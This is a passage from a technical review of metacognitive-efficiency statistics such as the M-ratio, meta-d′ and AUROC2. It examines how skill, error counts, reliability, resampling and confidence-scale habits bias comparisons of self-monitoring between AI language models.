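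| Redrawn evidence, half as informative, always on the side of the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Original evidence plus noise as large as the evidence's own noise | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Original evidence plus noise of a fixed size, while the evidence itself gets cleaner | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Separate evidence, half as informative, which can contradict the answer | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Original evidence plus an equal amount gathered after answering | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.76 |

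The first row uses the confidence model that the formula assumes. In the second, the system rates its confidence from a noisy copy of the evidence it used to answer, and the M-ratio hardly changes. The third row adds noise in the same way, but skill rises because the spread of the evidence shrinks from 1 to a half and then to a third, while the centres of the two curves stay 1 unit apart. The added noise always has a spread of 1, and the rating becomes "high" at the same point on the scale. The M-ratio falls by more than half, although the monitor has not changed. Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev predicted this effect.

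In a sense, the monitor in the third row does become less efficient, because it wastes more of the available information. A rating with a fixed amount of error loses more when the evidence is precise, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres is good enough for measuring a room but not a screw. The M-ratio therefore measures the monitor relative to the evidence it receives, rather than the quality of the monitor alone, and a system can lower its score by getting better at the task.

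In the fourth row, the rating draws on a second source that may disagree with the answer, for example evidence that favours "negative" after the system has answered "positive". The M-ratio is again almost constant but well above 0.5, even though the second source is only half as informative as the evidence used for the answer. The formula assumes that such disagreements never occur, so it overstates how informative the second source is. The last row describes a system that keeps collecting evidence after it has answered. Its M-ratios are all far above 1 and decline slightly as skill rises.

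Psychologists have proposed other models of confidence. In one family, the rating combines the evidence for the answer with a sense of how clear the stimulus was, whichever answer it favoured. In another, the noise grows with the strength of the evidence. In each of 13 experiments on human perception, at least one of ten rival models fits the ratings better than the model built into the M-ratio. The best-fitting model also changes with the task. For example, people judging the lengths of lines seem to form confidence differently from people judging numbers of dots.

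### Curves of unequal spread

The usual equations also assume that both curves have the same spread. When people try to detect a faint signal, the evidence typically varies more on trials with the signal than on trials without it. Researchers check for this by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at several cut-offs. The slope of the line, called the z-ROC slope, is 1 if the spreads are equal and less than 1 if the signal curve is wider.

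Suppose the no-signal curve is centred at 0 with a spread of 1, and the signal curve at 2.25 with a spread of 1.25, for a slope of 0.8. With the response criterion at a point k on this scale, the standard formula gives

d′ = (2.25 − k)/1.25 + k = 1.8 + 0.2k

So d′ is 1.8 with the criterion at 0, 2.0 at 1 and 2.2 at 2, although the curves haven't moved. An observer can raise its measured skill just by becoming more reluctant to say "yes". With a weak signal, an observer with real skill can even have a calculated d′ of 0, which leaves the M-ratio undefined. This happens if the signal curve is centred at 0.45 and the observer says "yes" to anything above −1.8, because its hit rate and false-alarm rate are then both 96%.

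Unequal spread also affects meta-d′, by a different amount for each answer. The table below shows this for an observer that adds no noise, rates its confidence by distance from the criterion, and favours neither answer. The signal curve is again 1.25 times as wide as the other.

| d′ | M-ratio for "yes" answers | M-ratio for "no" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.86 |

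Correct "yes" answers come from the wide curve, so many of them rest on very strong evidence. False alarms come from the narrow curve and rarely rest on evidence that strong, so confidence separates correct "yes" answers from false alarms unusually well. For "no" answers, the errors come from the wide curve, and more of them carry high confidence. The gap between the two columns is largest for the weakest observer, so a difference in skill could look like a difference in how well two systems monitor one kind of answer.

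The two distortions roughly cancel in a combined score if the observer favours neither answer. They need not cancel for a system that mostly says "no", because most of its errors are missed signals. This could matter for Servajean and Servajean's missing-word test, a detection task on which the AI systems differed greatly in skill. People usually show unequal spread in detection tasks. We can't tell from Rahnev's tests how much unequal spread matters in practice, because all the ratios and differences are calculated assuming equal spread. Rahnev notes that dropping this assumption might change the results.

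### The case for keeping the M-ratio

Rahnev defends the M-ratio mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. Critics have found real faults in the M-ratio, but they have rarely tested other measures in the same way. When Rahnev did, no measure clearly outperformed it. Three others did about equally well, and the rest were worse in at least one important respect, such as a strong dependence on skill or low precision.

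Rahnev also argues that simulations cannot replace data from people, because nobody knows in advance how well the simulated confidence models describe reality. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject the M-ratio because of the third row in the table of confidence models, since the M-ratio falls far less steeply in the human data. But Rausch and colleagues used settings estimated from real experiments as well as invented ones, and some of the estimated settings still produced large correlations. The M-ratio could also be the best available measure without being fair, because all the available measures may depend somewhat on skill.

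Another reply is that skill and self-monitoring may really be related, and Guggenmos considers both a positive and a negative relationship. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so people who are good at a task may also be better at judging their answers. A large analysis of the Dunning–Kruger effect by Jansen and colleagues supports this, finding that poor performers also have a noisier sense of their own accuracy. In that case the M-ratio's bias is worse than the slope of −0.08 suggests, because a real positive relationship offsets part of it. Alternatively, some of the negative slope may be real, because people may have limited attention, so that those who put more into the answer have less left for the rating.

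Comparisons between people cannot separate these possibilities. Guggenmos puts the burden of proof on those who claim the measure is independent of skill, which seems right for AI comparisons too. Rahnev's comparison within people helps because each person serves as their own control, but a person might still attend less to their confidence when the task is easy.

### What carries over to AI systems

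The human evidence covers a limited range of skill. Rahnev excluded people whose accuracy was below 60% or above 95%, or who gave the same answer or the same rating on more than 85% of trials, because their scores can be unstable. This removed only 58 of 1,091 people. On a two-choice task with a neutral criterion, the accuracy limits correspond to d′ values of about 0.5 and 3.3. Guggenmos also set a minimum d′ of 0.5, and very few people in the Confidence Database have a d′ above 3.1.

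AI systems often fall outside this range. A strong system may score 98% on an established test (a d′ of 4.1), while a small one guesses on the same questions. Extending the slope of −0.08 to such a pair would be risky, especially since the relationship in Guggenmos's simulation is not linear. The M-ratio rises with skill near chance and falls above a d′ of about 2. A comparison between a system that barely beats guessing and one of moderate skill could therefore be biased in favour of the stronger system, and a comparison between a moderate and an excellent one in favour of the weaker.

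Experiments on human perception also usually change skill by making the stimulus clearer. AI systems differ in size, training data and training methods, and any of these could affect the noise in the rating as well as the noise in the evidence for the answer. If both kinds of noise shrink together, the M-ratio should stay nearly constant, as in the second row of the table of confidence models. If training improves the answers but leaves the ratings as crude as before, the M-ratio should drop steeply, as in the third row. We can't tell from the human slope which case is closer to what happens in language models.

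It is also unclear which model of confidence fits AI systems. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) describes two accounts of verbalised confidence that mirror a long debate about human confidence. On a first-order account, the written rating just reflects the token probabilities, the same signal that determined the answer. On a second-order account, the system separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question, using partly independent information. The paper also distinguishes between a rating the system computes only when asked and one it computes while answering and stores for later.

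*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives evidence against the simplest first-order account. In four systems that answer without extended reasoning, verbalised confidence was a much better predictor of whether the system would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning systems on four sets of questions. Calibrated token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. Earlier work had shown that an internal state formed just after the answer helps produce the written rating. This state already contained information about the later decision to abstain before the system had received that option. In Google's Gemma 4, changing internal activity along a direction specific to verbalised confidence also changed how the system abstained.

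If written ratings mostly reflect readiness to commit, any variation in that readiness that is unrelated to correctness lowers the M-ratio, just as a loss of information would. A company could change the M-ratio by training its system to decline doubtful questions more or less often, without changing the system's skill or its information about its own errors. None of the confidence models in the table includes a separate tendency to commit, and psychologists did not design meta-d′ to correct for one.

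Token-probability confidence has a different problem. Suppose a system always gives the more probable of two answers, and the experimenter uses that answer's probability as its confidence. The same number then determines both the answer and the confidence, so no information can be lost between them. If the evidence followed the assumed curves, the M-ratio would be exactly 1 for every system, whatever its skill. A value of 0.8 would have to come from chance, coarse rounding of the probabilities, or evidence that does not follow those curves, not from poor self-monitoring. If the system instead picks its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its confidence will sometimes be low because it gave the less likely answer, which can push the M-ratio above 1.

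The wording and timing of the request for confidence could also affect the M-ratio. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asked for confidence in a separate step, in which each system saw the question, the four options and its own earlier answer, then chose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A system that rereads the question might gather new evidence, like the observer in the last row of the table of confidence models, whose M-ratio was near 1.8. A system that writes its answer and rating together has less opportunity to do so. A comparison should therefore obtain ratings in the same way from every system, although even identical prompts do not guarantee that two systems form their confidence by the same process.

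The M-ratio's dependence on skill matters most when the weaker system scores higher. Suppose a system with d′ = 1 has an M-ratio of 0.9 and one with d′ = 3 has 0.6. The average human slope would account for 0.16 of the 0.3 gap, and noise of a fixed size could account for all of it, since the values in the third row of the table fall from 0.52 to 0.21 over the same range. The result would therefore be weak evidence that the stronger system is worse at monitoring itself. If the stronger system had the higher M-ratio, skill would be a less likely explanation, because the known bias mostly lowers the stronger system's score over this range.

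## Trial counts and the shortage of errors in accurate systems

The comparisons so far mostly treated each M-ratio as exact. But it is estimated from a limited number of questions, and its chance error depends on skill as well as on that number. A strong system makes few mistakes, so there is little data on how it rates them. A weak system makes plenty of mistakes but has a small d′, and dividing by a small, uncertain number makes the ratio very uncertain. Two systems can therefore answer the same 1,000 questions and monitor themselves equally well, yet get M-ratios of very different precision.

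### Few errors in accurate systems

The effect is easiest to calculate for AUROC2. Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of the area under a ROC curve, which is the typical size of its chance error. If A is the area, R the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The table applies it to three systems that each answer 1,000 questions and have an AUROC2 of 0.8.

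| Accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error of AUROC2 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 700 | 300 | 0.014 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| 93.3% | 933 | 67 | 0.022 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 | 0.052 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

AUROC2 is the same in every row to isolate the effect of the number of errors, although on a two-choice task an ideal observer with 70% accuracy could reach only about 0.67. The interval for the most accurate system is nearly four times as wide as for the least accurate one.

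Extra correct answers hardly reduce an accurate system's standard error. If the system with 99% accuracy answered another 1,000 questions and got them all right, its standard error would fall only from 0.0524 to 0.0520. To match the precision of the system with 70% accuracy, it would need about 144 errors, which at its accuracy would take about 14,400 questions.

The best current systems make this few errors on some published tests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 systems 544 questions that are easy for people. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, or between 11 and 22 errors each. If a system with 97% accuracy also rated its confidence and had an AUROC2 of 0.8, its 16 or so errors would give that AUROC2 a standard error of about 0.043. Two such systems would have to differ by about 0.12 for the difference to be statistically significant.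 These figures assume that errors are independent, but the questions come in families of four built from the same original, and errors within a family may share a cause, which would make both figures larger.

The M-ratio has the same problem. With a neutral response criterion and a fine confidence scale, an AUROC2 of 0.8 corresponds to a meta-d′ of 2, and a change of 0.01 in AUROC2 shifts meta-d′ by about 0.08. The system with 99% accuracy has a d′ of 4.65, so its M-ratio is 0.43, with a standard error of roughly 0.1. The true value could easily lie between about 0.25 and 0.6. The system with 93.3% accuracy has an M-ratio of 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.07.

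A system may also make no errors. Its hit rate is then 1 and its false-alarm rate 0, which makes d′ infinite unless researchers correct the counts. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2023), in *Evaluating false positive rates of standard and hierarchical measures of metacognitive accuracy*, add 1 divided by twice the number of confidence levels to every cell. This adds the equivalent of two imaginary trials, one right and one wrong. With these corrected counts, a perfect score gives a d′ of about 4.7 on 100 questions and 6.2 on 1,000. The ratings for wrong answers then come only from the imaginary wrong trial, so the M-ratio contains no information about how the system rates its mistakes.

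### Instability near chance

A system with 60% accuracy on a two-choice task makes 100 errors in only 250 questions, but its d′ is just 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.16. The measured d′ could easily be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.82. If the true M-ratio is 0.8, meta-d′ is about 0.41. Even if meta-d′ were measured perfectly, the error in d′ could produce an M-ratio anywhere from 0.5 to 2.1.

Meta-d′ is also estimated with error. When the errors in both meta-d′ and d′ are included, the standard error of the M-ratio at 60% accuracy is about 0.5 with 250 questions and 0.25 with 1,000. Even with 1,000 questions, that is more than twice the standard error for the system with 99% accuracy, which made only 10 errors. The M-ratio can therefore be estimated less precisely for a system near chance than for one near the ceiling.

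When accuracy is even closer to chance, the score can lose its meaning because measured d′ can be zero or negative. This happens on about 8% of 200-question tests for a system whose true accuracy is 55%. Guggenmos points out a different problem with negative meta-d′. If meta-d′ is −0.2, the M-ratio is −0.4 when d′ is 0.5 but −0.1 when d′ is 2. The more skilled system gets the better score, although its ratings fall further short of what its skill makes possible.

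Such values are not rare in people. In Guggenmos's main sample, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the shares were 4% and 10%. Guggenmos recommends raising negative values to 0 and lowering values above 1.6 to 1.6. This makes scores from small human samples more repeatable but has no benefit above about 600 trials. The upper limit is twice the human median of 0.8, so there is no particular reason to use it for AI systems. Moving a score to a limit also hides how uncertain it was.

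Researchers can avoid both extremes by choosing questions of suitable difficulty. Guggenmos recommends an accuracy of about 80%, which gives 200 errors in 1,000 questions and a d′ of about 1.7. Researchers can choose questions that produce this accuracy for one system, but two systems of very different skill cannot both score 80% on the same questions.

### How repeatable are people's scores?

Psychologists usually describe precision with a reliability coefficient. They measure each person twice and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A value of 1 means that people keep the same relative positions, and 0 means that the first score does not help predict the second.

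Guggenmos split each person's trials into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves and correlated the M-ratios from the two. With fewer than 400 trials in each half, the correlation was 0.6 or lower, and a person's score in one half was on average no closer to their own score in the other half than to the group's average. The correlation rose to about 0.7 with 400 to 600 trials and to 0.85 with 600 to 800.

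Accuracy mattered as much as the number of trials in Guggenmos's simulations, where the observers ranged from ideal self-monitors to ones that rated at random. At 60% accuracy, the correlation was only 0.2 with 250 trials and about 0.4 with 400 to 600, and reaching 0.6 took around 1,000 trials. At 80% accuracy, the correlation was about 0.8 with 400 to 600 trials.

Rahnev reports much higher figures. For the M-ratio, the correlation between odd and even trials was about 0.85 with only 100 trials in each half. But when 70 people did the same task on six different days, the agreement between days was only 0.16 with 50 trials per day, 0.23 with 100, 0.29 with 200 and 0.42 with 400.

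Part of the disagreement is only about names. Guggenmos calls the odd–even correlation "test-retest reliability", but both halves come from the same sessions, so Rahnev calls it "split-half reliability" and uses "test-retest" only for comparisons between days. Overnight changes in tiredness or in how strictly someone uses the scale affect both halves of a day's data equally, so they lower test-retest reliability but not split-half reliability.

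This cannot explain why the two split-half results differ. Rahnev suggests that the difference comes from the data, because many of the studies Guggenmos used mixed several conditions, while Rahnev analysed three large datasets one condition at a time. But the simulations had no mixed conditions either, and their correlations at 100 trials were still much lower than 0.85.

There are other reasons to doubt the higher figure. With 80% accuracy and 100 trials, the M-ratio's standard error is roughly 0.28. For two such halves to correlate at 0.85, the standard deviation of people's true M-ratios would have to be about 0.65, nearly as large as the typical M-ratio. The average split-half correlation across all 17 measures also rose from 0.42 for 50 trials to 0.86 for 100, while the usual formula for doubling the length of a test, 2r/(1 + r), predicts a rise to only 0.60. Odd and even trials from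 one short block may share brief changes in attention, which would raise the correlation but would not explain the jump between 50 and 100 trials.

Another of Rahnev's tests does show precision growing with the square root of the number of trials, as statistical theory predicts. The test spoils 2% of the trials by lowering confidence one point on right answers and raising it one point on wrong ones, then compares the drop in each score with the score's normal chance variation. The average drop was 0.35 standard deviations with 50 trials, 0.50 with 100, 0.70 with 200 and 1.04 with 400, so each doubling improved precision by a factor of about 1.4. For planning experiments with AI systems, this rule and calculated standard errors are a better guide than the assumption that 100 questions are enough.

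The low test-retest figures come from a single dataset, although Rahnev cites a study of 25 people that also found low values. AUROC2 and meta-d′ had higher test-retest reliability, at 0.73 and 0.71 with 400 trials. Skill may explain the difference, because both depend strongly on d′, which measures skill and had a reliability of 0.84. A measure can therefore be more repeatable partly because it fails to remove the effect of skill, so high reliability alone is a poor reason to choose it for comparing systems of unequal skill.

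Reliability may also depend on when people give their ratings. In Guggenmos's analysis, the average split-half correlation was 0.83 in studies where people gave their answer and rating together, and 0.51 where the rating came afterwards. Other differences between the studies could explain this gap. Researchers could test this directly with AI systems by asking the same system the same questions in both formats.

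### Reliability among a handful of AI systems

A reliability coefficient does not describe the measure alone. It also depends on how much the people or systems tested really differ:

reliability = (true spread)² / [(true spread)² + (standard error)²]

If the standard error of an M-ratio is 0.1, the reliability is 0.8 in a group of people whose true M-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2. Among AI systems whose true M-ratios have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the reliability is 0.2, even though the measurement is equally precise. So a reliability of 0.85 in people does not guarantee that the same number of questions will separate two AI systems.

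Researchers also cannot estimate the coefficient well from a few systems. A correlation of 0.85 from 70 people has a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.90, while the same correlation from five AI systems has an interval of about −0.13 to 0.99. The five systems are also not a random sample from any population, because researchers choose them and several may come from the same company. The standard error of the difference between two systems' scores is more useful for comparing them.

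An AI system's score can vary for several reasons, even though the system has no direct equivalent of a second day of testing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two of them. Prediction noise is the variation between a system's answers when it gets the same question repeatedly. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be on the test. Researchers usually cannot measure prediction noise in people, because people remember what they thought the first time, but an AI system can start afresh each time.

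Repeating questions reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Suppose the system with 99% accuracy answers its 1,000 questions ten times, making about 100 errors in total. If it fails the same ten questions every time, the 100 errors effectively count as ten, and the standard error of its AUROC2 stays near 0.05. If it fails a new random set of questions each time, the standard error falls to about 0.017. Real systems probably lie in between. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing AI systems, groups repeated answers to the same question because treating them as independent makes the standard error too small.

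The wording of the prompt is another source of variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied AI systems that grade or classify text. Their verdicts depend on how the researcher phrases the instructions and which system does the judging. In two applications, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct intervals would be about two to three times as wide. Adding questions made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed while the variation between prompts remained. Messing did not study confidence ratings, but a request for a rating can also be phrased in many ways. If one wording gives an M-ratio of 0.6 and an equally reasonable one gives 0.8, an interval of ±0.03 from a single wording is misleadingly narrow.

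Servajean and Servajean point out that if a system's efficiency differs greatly between tasks, researchers can't generalise from one task to the system's metacognition as a whole. A second set of questions from the same source would show how consistent the score is for that kind of question, but researchers would need new tasks to find out whether it applies more widely.

### Intervals from resampled questions

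The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the M-ratio without a special formula. For a test with 1,000 questions, the researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates d′ and meta-d′. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting M-ratios form the interval. Treating d′ as known instead of recalculating it each time would make the interval too narrow, especially when accuracy is near chance.

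Researchers already use this method to check rankings of AI systems. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials science, resampled its problems 10,000 times to compare five general-purpose systems, and GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of the resamples. Two Qwen systems scored 18.7 points apart on the same test, although they had scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an easier one. Harder questions can reveal differences in skill that don't show on an easy test, and they provide more errors for measuring self-monitoring.

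Related questions have to be resampled together. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, had 1,200 comparisons in groups of six that shared a background and proposals. Resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. For *Humanity's First Exam*, this would mean resampling 136 families instead of 544 questions.

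The bootstrap cannot make up for missing errors. If a system makes ten mistakes and gives none of them its top confidence rating, no resample will contain a top-rated mistake, and the interval will not reflect that possibility. But even if the true share of such mistakes were 26%, a sample of ten would contain none about 5% of the time. These confident mistakes matter most for self-monitoring, so a narrow bootstrap interval from very few errors can be falsely reassuring.

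When two systems answer the same questions, a paired comparison can be more precise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two systems. If both systems do badly on the same questions, part of their chance error is shared and cancels out of the difference:

SE(difference)² = SE(first)² + SE(second)² − 2 × covariance

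Researchers can compare two systems' M-ratios by drawing the same questions for both systems in each bootstrap resample, calculating both M-ratios, and recording the difference. They cannot subtract scores question by question because an M-ratio cannot be calculated from a single question.

For average scores, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired analysis can. The gain is probably less for M-ratios of unequal systems. If each M-ratio has a standard error of 0.10 and the estimates correlate at 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.14 to 0.10. But if the standard errors are 0.10 and 0.03, as they might be when one system makes very few errors, pairing reduces it only from 0.104 to 0.089 at the same correlation. The correlation may also be lower, because a system with 10 errors can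 share at most 10 of them with a system that makes 300.

### Shrinkage and false positives

In a simple version of hierarchical estimation, each system's estimate is a weighted average of its own score and the group's average. The weight on its own score is its reliability, given by the formula above. Suppose the group's average M-ratio is 0.8 and the true spread is 0.2. Two systems both have a measured M-ratio of 0.5, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.2. The first system's score gets a weight of 0.94, so its estimate is 0.52. The second system's score gets a weight of 0.5, so its estimate is 0.65.

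The two systems had the same measured efficiency, but the one with less precise data now appears better. If that system has little data because it makes few errors, its skill has affected its score. If the group average were lower than the measured efficiency, the same process would make the system look worse. Guggenmos also warns that hierarchical scores from separate studies are not comparable, because each depends on its own group's average. For the same reason, adding one very inefficient AI system to a comparison could lower the scores of all the others.

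Shrinkage can also create differences between groups. Rausch and Zehetleitner simulated 5,000 experiments by resampling people and trials from 46 datasets in the Confidence Database. The two groups in each experiment came from the same pool of people, so every significant difference was a false positive. A sound test should produce a false positive in 5% of experiments.

| Analysis | False positives |
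|---|---|
| AUROC2, comparison of averages (t-test) | 4.7% |
| M-ratio, comparison of averages (t-test) | 4.1% |
| Logarithm of the M-ratio, comparison of averages (t-test) | 5.3% |
| M-ratio, comparison of ranks | 5.0% |
| HMeta-d, separate prior for each group | 6.7% |
| HMeta-d, prior on the difference between groups | 4.5% |
| Regression, same link between confidence and accuracy for everyone | 29.5% |
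| Regression, separate link for each person | 4.7% |

The t-test on M-ratios is slightly too conservative, probably because extreme values make the groups look more variable than they are. HMeta-d, Fleming's hierarchical program, gives too many false positives when each group has its own prior, because it then pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average and exaggerates the difference between the groups. Using a single prior on that difference solves the problem.

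The regressions predict whether an answer is correct from its confidence rating. The first assumes that this relationship is equally strong in everyone. When it varies between people, the regression treats thousands of trials from a limited number of people as independent evidence about the groups. It gave more false positives when accuracy was higher and when there were more trials, and AI experiments often have both. A researcher could make a similar mistake by running one AI system 20 times and treating the runs as 20 participants. The runs would show how much that system's answers vary, but they would not be a sample of different systems.

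Comparing many systems adds to the risk of false positives. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so with a 5% false-positive rate for each pair, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all ten systems were equal. *evalci* therefore adjusts its significance tests for the number of comparisons.

In these simulations, both groups had the same average skill apart from chance differences, so the rates in the table exclude false positives caused by unequal skill. Suppose two systems with 69% and 93% accuracy monitor themselves equally well, but the stronger one's M-ratio is 0.16 lower, in line with the average human slope. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, and roughly a fifth of such comparisons would be statistically significant. With 20,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.03, and almost all such comparisons would be significant.

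## Differences in how systems use a confidence scale

Metacognitive bias is a system's general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings, and asking more questions does not correct for it. One system may write "95" after almost every answer, while another spreads its ratings between 50 and 90. This bias modestly affects the M-ratio in people, although in theory it should not. AI systems have stronger rating tendencies, which differ from one system to the next.

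### Why a bias towards high ratings matters

In signal detection theory, a bias towards high ratings moves the confidence criteria but not the two evidence curves. For example, an ideal observer with d′ = 2, a neutral response criterion and a high/low confidence scale might report high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than 0.5 from the response criterion. It would then do so on 82% of its correct answers and 42% of its wrong ones. With a cut-off of 1.5, the shares are 37% and 4%. Meta-d′ is 2 in both cases, because the fit estimates the confidence criteria separately. AUROC2 on this two-level scale changes with the cut-off. It is 0.70 at 0.5, 0.73 at 1 and 0.66 at 1.5.

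Differences in how systems use the confidence scale can affect the M-ratio if high ratings are noisier than low ones. Suppose the observer's cut-off for a high rating varies between questions, in proportion to its usual distance from the response criterion. About two thirds of the time, it lies between 0.6 and 1.65 times its usual value. The table compares an observer that gives high ratings readily with one that gives them sparingly.

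| | Readily | Sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cut-off | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct answers with high confidence, no noise | 82% | 37% |
| Wrong answers with high confidence, no noise | 42% | 4% |
| Correct answers with high confidence, with noise | 79% | 37% |
| Wrong answers with high confidence, with noise | 41% | 8% |
| M-ratio, no noise | 1 | 1 |
| M-ratio, with noise | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The noise barely affects the first observer. For the second, it doubles the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, because the cut-off sometimes drops low enough for weak evidence to meet it. Both observers have the same skill and the same proportional noise, so a fair measure would give them equal scores, but the M-ratio is higher for the one that gives high ratings more freely.

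### Evidence that high ratings are noisier

Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*, tested whether people's ratings behave like this. They used the striped-pattern experiment that Rahnev later used to compare easy and hard trials, in which 20 people each completed 2,800 trials. Average accuracy at the three levels of contrast was 67%, 77% and 89%. With a single click, people chose left or right and rated their confidence from 50 to 100. A points system rewarded them most when their ratings matched their real chance of being right.

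The researchers then split the ratings into high and low at each of the 49 cut-offs from 51 to 99, and calculated the M-ratio each time. The M-ratio fell steadily as the cut-off rose, at all three contrasts, though it would have stayed the same if the standard theory were right. AUROC2 was highest for middle cut-offs, as it is for an ideal observer. In five earlier experiments with four-point scales, the M-ratio was also lower with the highest cut-off than with the lowest.

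The z-ROC curves, used earlier to check for unequal spread, also suggested metacognitive noise. Without such noise they should be straight, but the measured curves bent downwards, and bent more at higher contrast. Ratings near the ends of the scale separated left from right less well than the answers themselves did.

Part of this decline could be an artefact. Very high cut-offs leave few errors, and meta-d′ cannot be calculated for someone with none. Leaving those people out makes errors look more common than they are and lowers the average score. When Shekhar and Rahnev dropped every cut-off with more than a 5% chance of producing no errors, the decline shrank. It remained significant at the two higher contrasts but disappeared at the lowest.

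They also compared three confidence models: one with no metacognitive noise, one with noise of a fixed size, and one with lognormal noise that grows with distance from the response criterion. The lognormal model fitted best. On a score that penalises extra parameters, it beat the noiseless model by an average of 30 points and the fixed-noise model by 17. The fixed-noise model also wrongly predicted that the M-ratio would rise with the cut-off. But the size of the lognormal model's advantage varied a lot between people. One person accounted for 133 points of its advantage over fixed noise, more than a third of the total for all 20, and for some people the three models fitted about equally well.

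People in this experiment also used the scale very differently, even though they earned points for accurate ratings. *Metacognitive Information Theory* plots the ratings of three of them. One kept to low ratings, one to high ratings, and one to the middle, with spikes at very high confidence.

### The recoding test

Reducing a scale to two levels throws away a lot of data and often leaves cells with few or no answers. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias*, developed a gentler test that removes only one level. It turns a four-point scale into a three-point scale in two ways:

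| Original rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence version | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| High-confidence version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

One person in the study used the four ratings on 4%, 26%, 53% and 17% of trials. The shares of the three new ratings were 30%, 53% and 17% in the low-confidence version, and 4%, 26% and 70% in the high-confidence version. The person seems cautious in the first version and very sure in the second, although both come from the same answers and original ratings. Since d′ is identical, any change in the M-ratio comes from the new ratings alone.

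Xue and colleagues applied the test to three online tasks, in which people judged whether a grid had more Xs or Os, whether it had more red or blue, or which of two boxes had more dots. The high-confidence version gave the higher M-ratio in all three. The differences were small to medium (0.31, 0.30 and 0.14 standard deviations) and statistically significant, with 353 to 487 people per task. The relationship was weaker when comparing different people. Those with higher average confidence had slightly higher M-ratios in the first two tasks (correlations of 0.13 and 0.16), but not in the third.

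The two versions also lose different information, since the low-confidence version no longer separates ratings 1 and 2 and the high-confidence version no longer separates 3 and 4. If the equations were right, neither loss would change meta-d′ on average. The result is therefore consistent with the boundary between the top two ratings being the less reliable one, but it does not show that becoming more confident improves anyone's self-monitoring.

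Rahnev later ran the same test on all 17 measures, using three datasets with 70, 22 and 20 people. On average, moving from the low-confidence to the high-confidence version raised AUROC2 by 0.51 standard deviations, meta-d′ by 0.44 and the M-ratio by 0.27. The M-ratio's change was not statistically significant in any one dataset, but these groups were much smaller than those of Xue and colleagues. Meta-noise, the lognormal model's estimate of metacognitive noise, fell by 0.21. Rahnev suggests using meta-noise as a check because it changes in the opposite direction to the M-ratio. However, less noise means better monitoring, so both measures may be biased in the same direction.

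Dividing by d′ thus reduces the effect of metacognitive bias without removing it, and the remaining effect could hide or exaggerate the effect of skill. If the stronger of two systems also gives higher confidence ratings, its skill tends to lower its M-ratio while its confidence tends to raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel exactly. If the stronger system gives lower ratings, both effects tend to lower its M-ratio.

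### Three numbers for most answers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) studied how AI systems use the confidence scales they are given. They tested six systems on 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 1,319 school maths problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each system wrote its answer and then rated its confidence as a whole number. The instructions defined the bottom of the scale as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty.

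On a confidence scale from 0 to 100, each system's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of all the ratings it gave. No system used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and one used only 15. The systems also differed in which rating they gave most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95, and 85% of those answers were right, so the lower rating went with higher accuracy.

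Dai and Wang then tried scales with a maximum of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and scales that ended at 100 but started at 20, 40 or 60. The table gives some of the efficiency scores, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| System | Favourite rating on 0–100 | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
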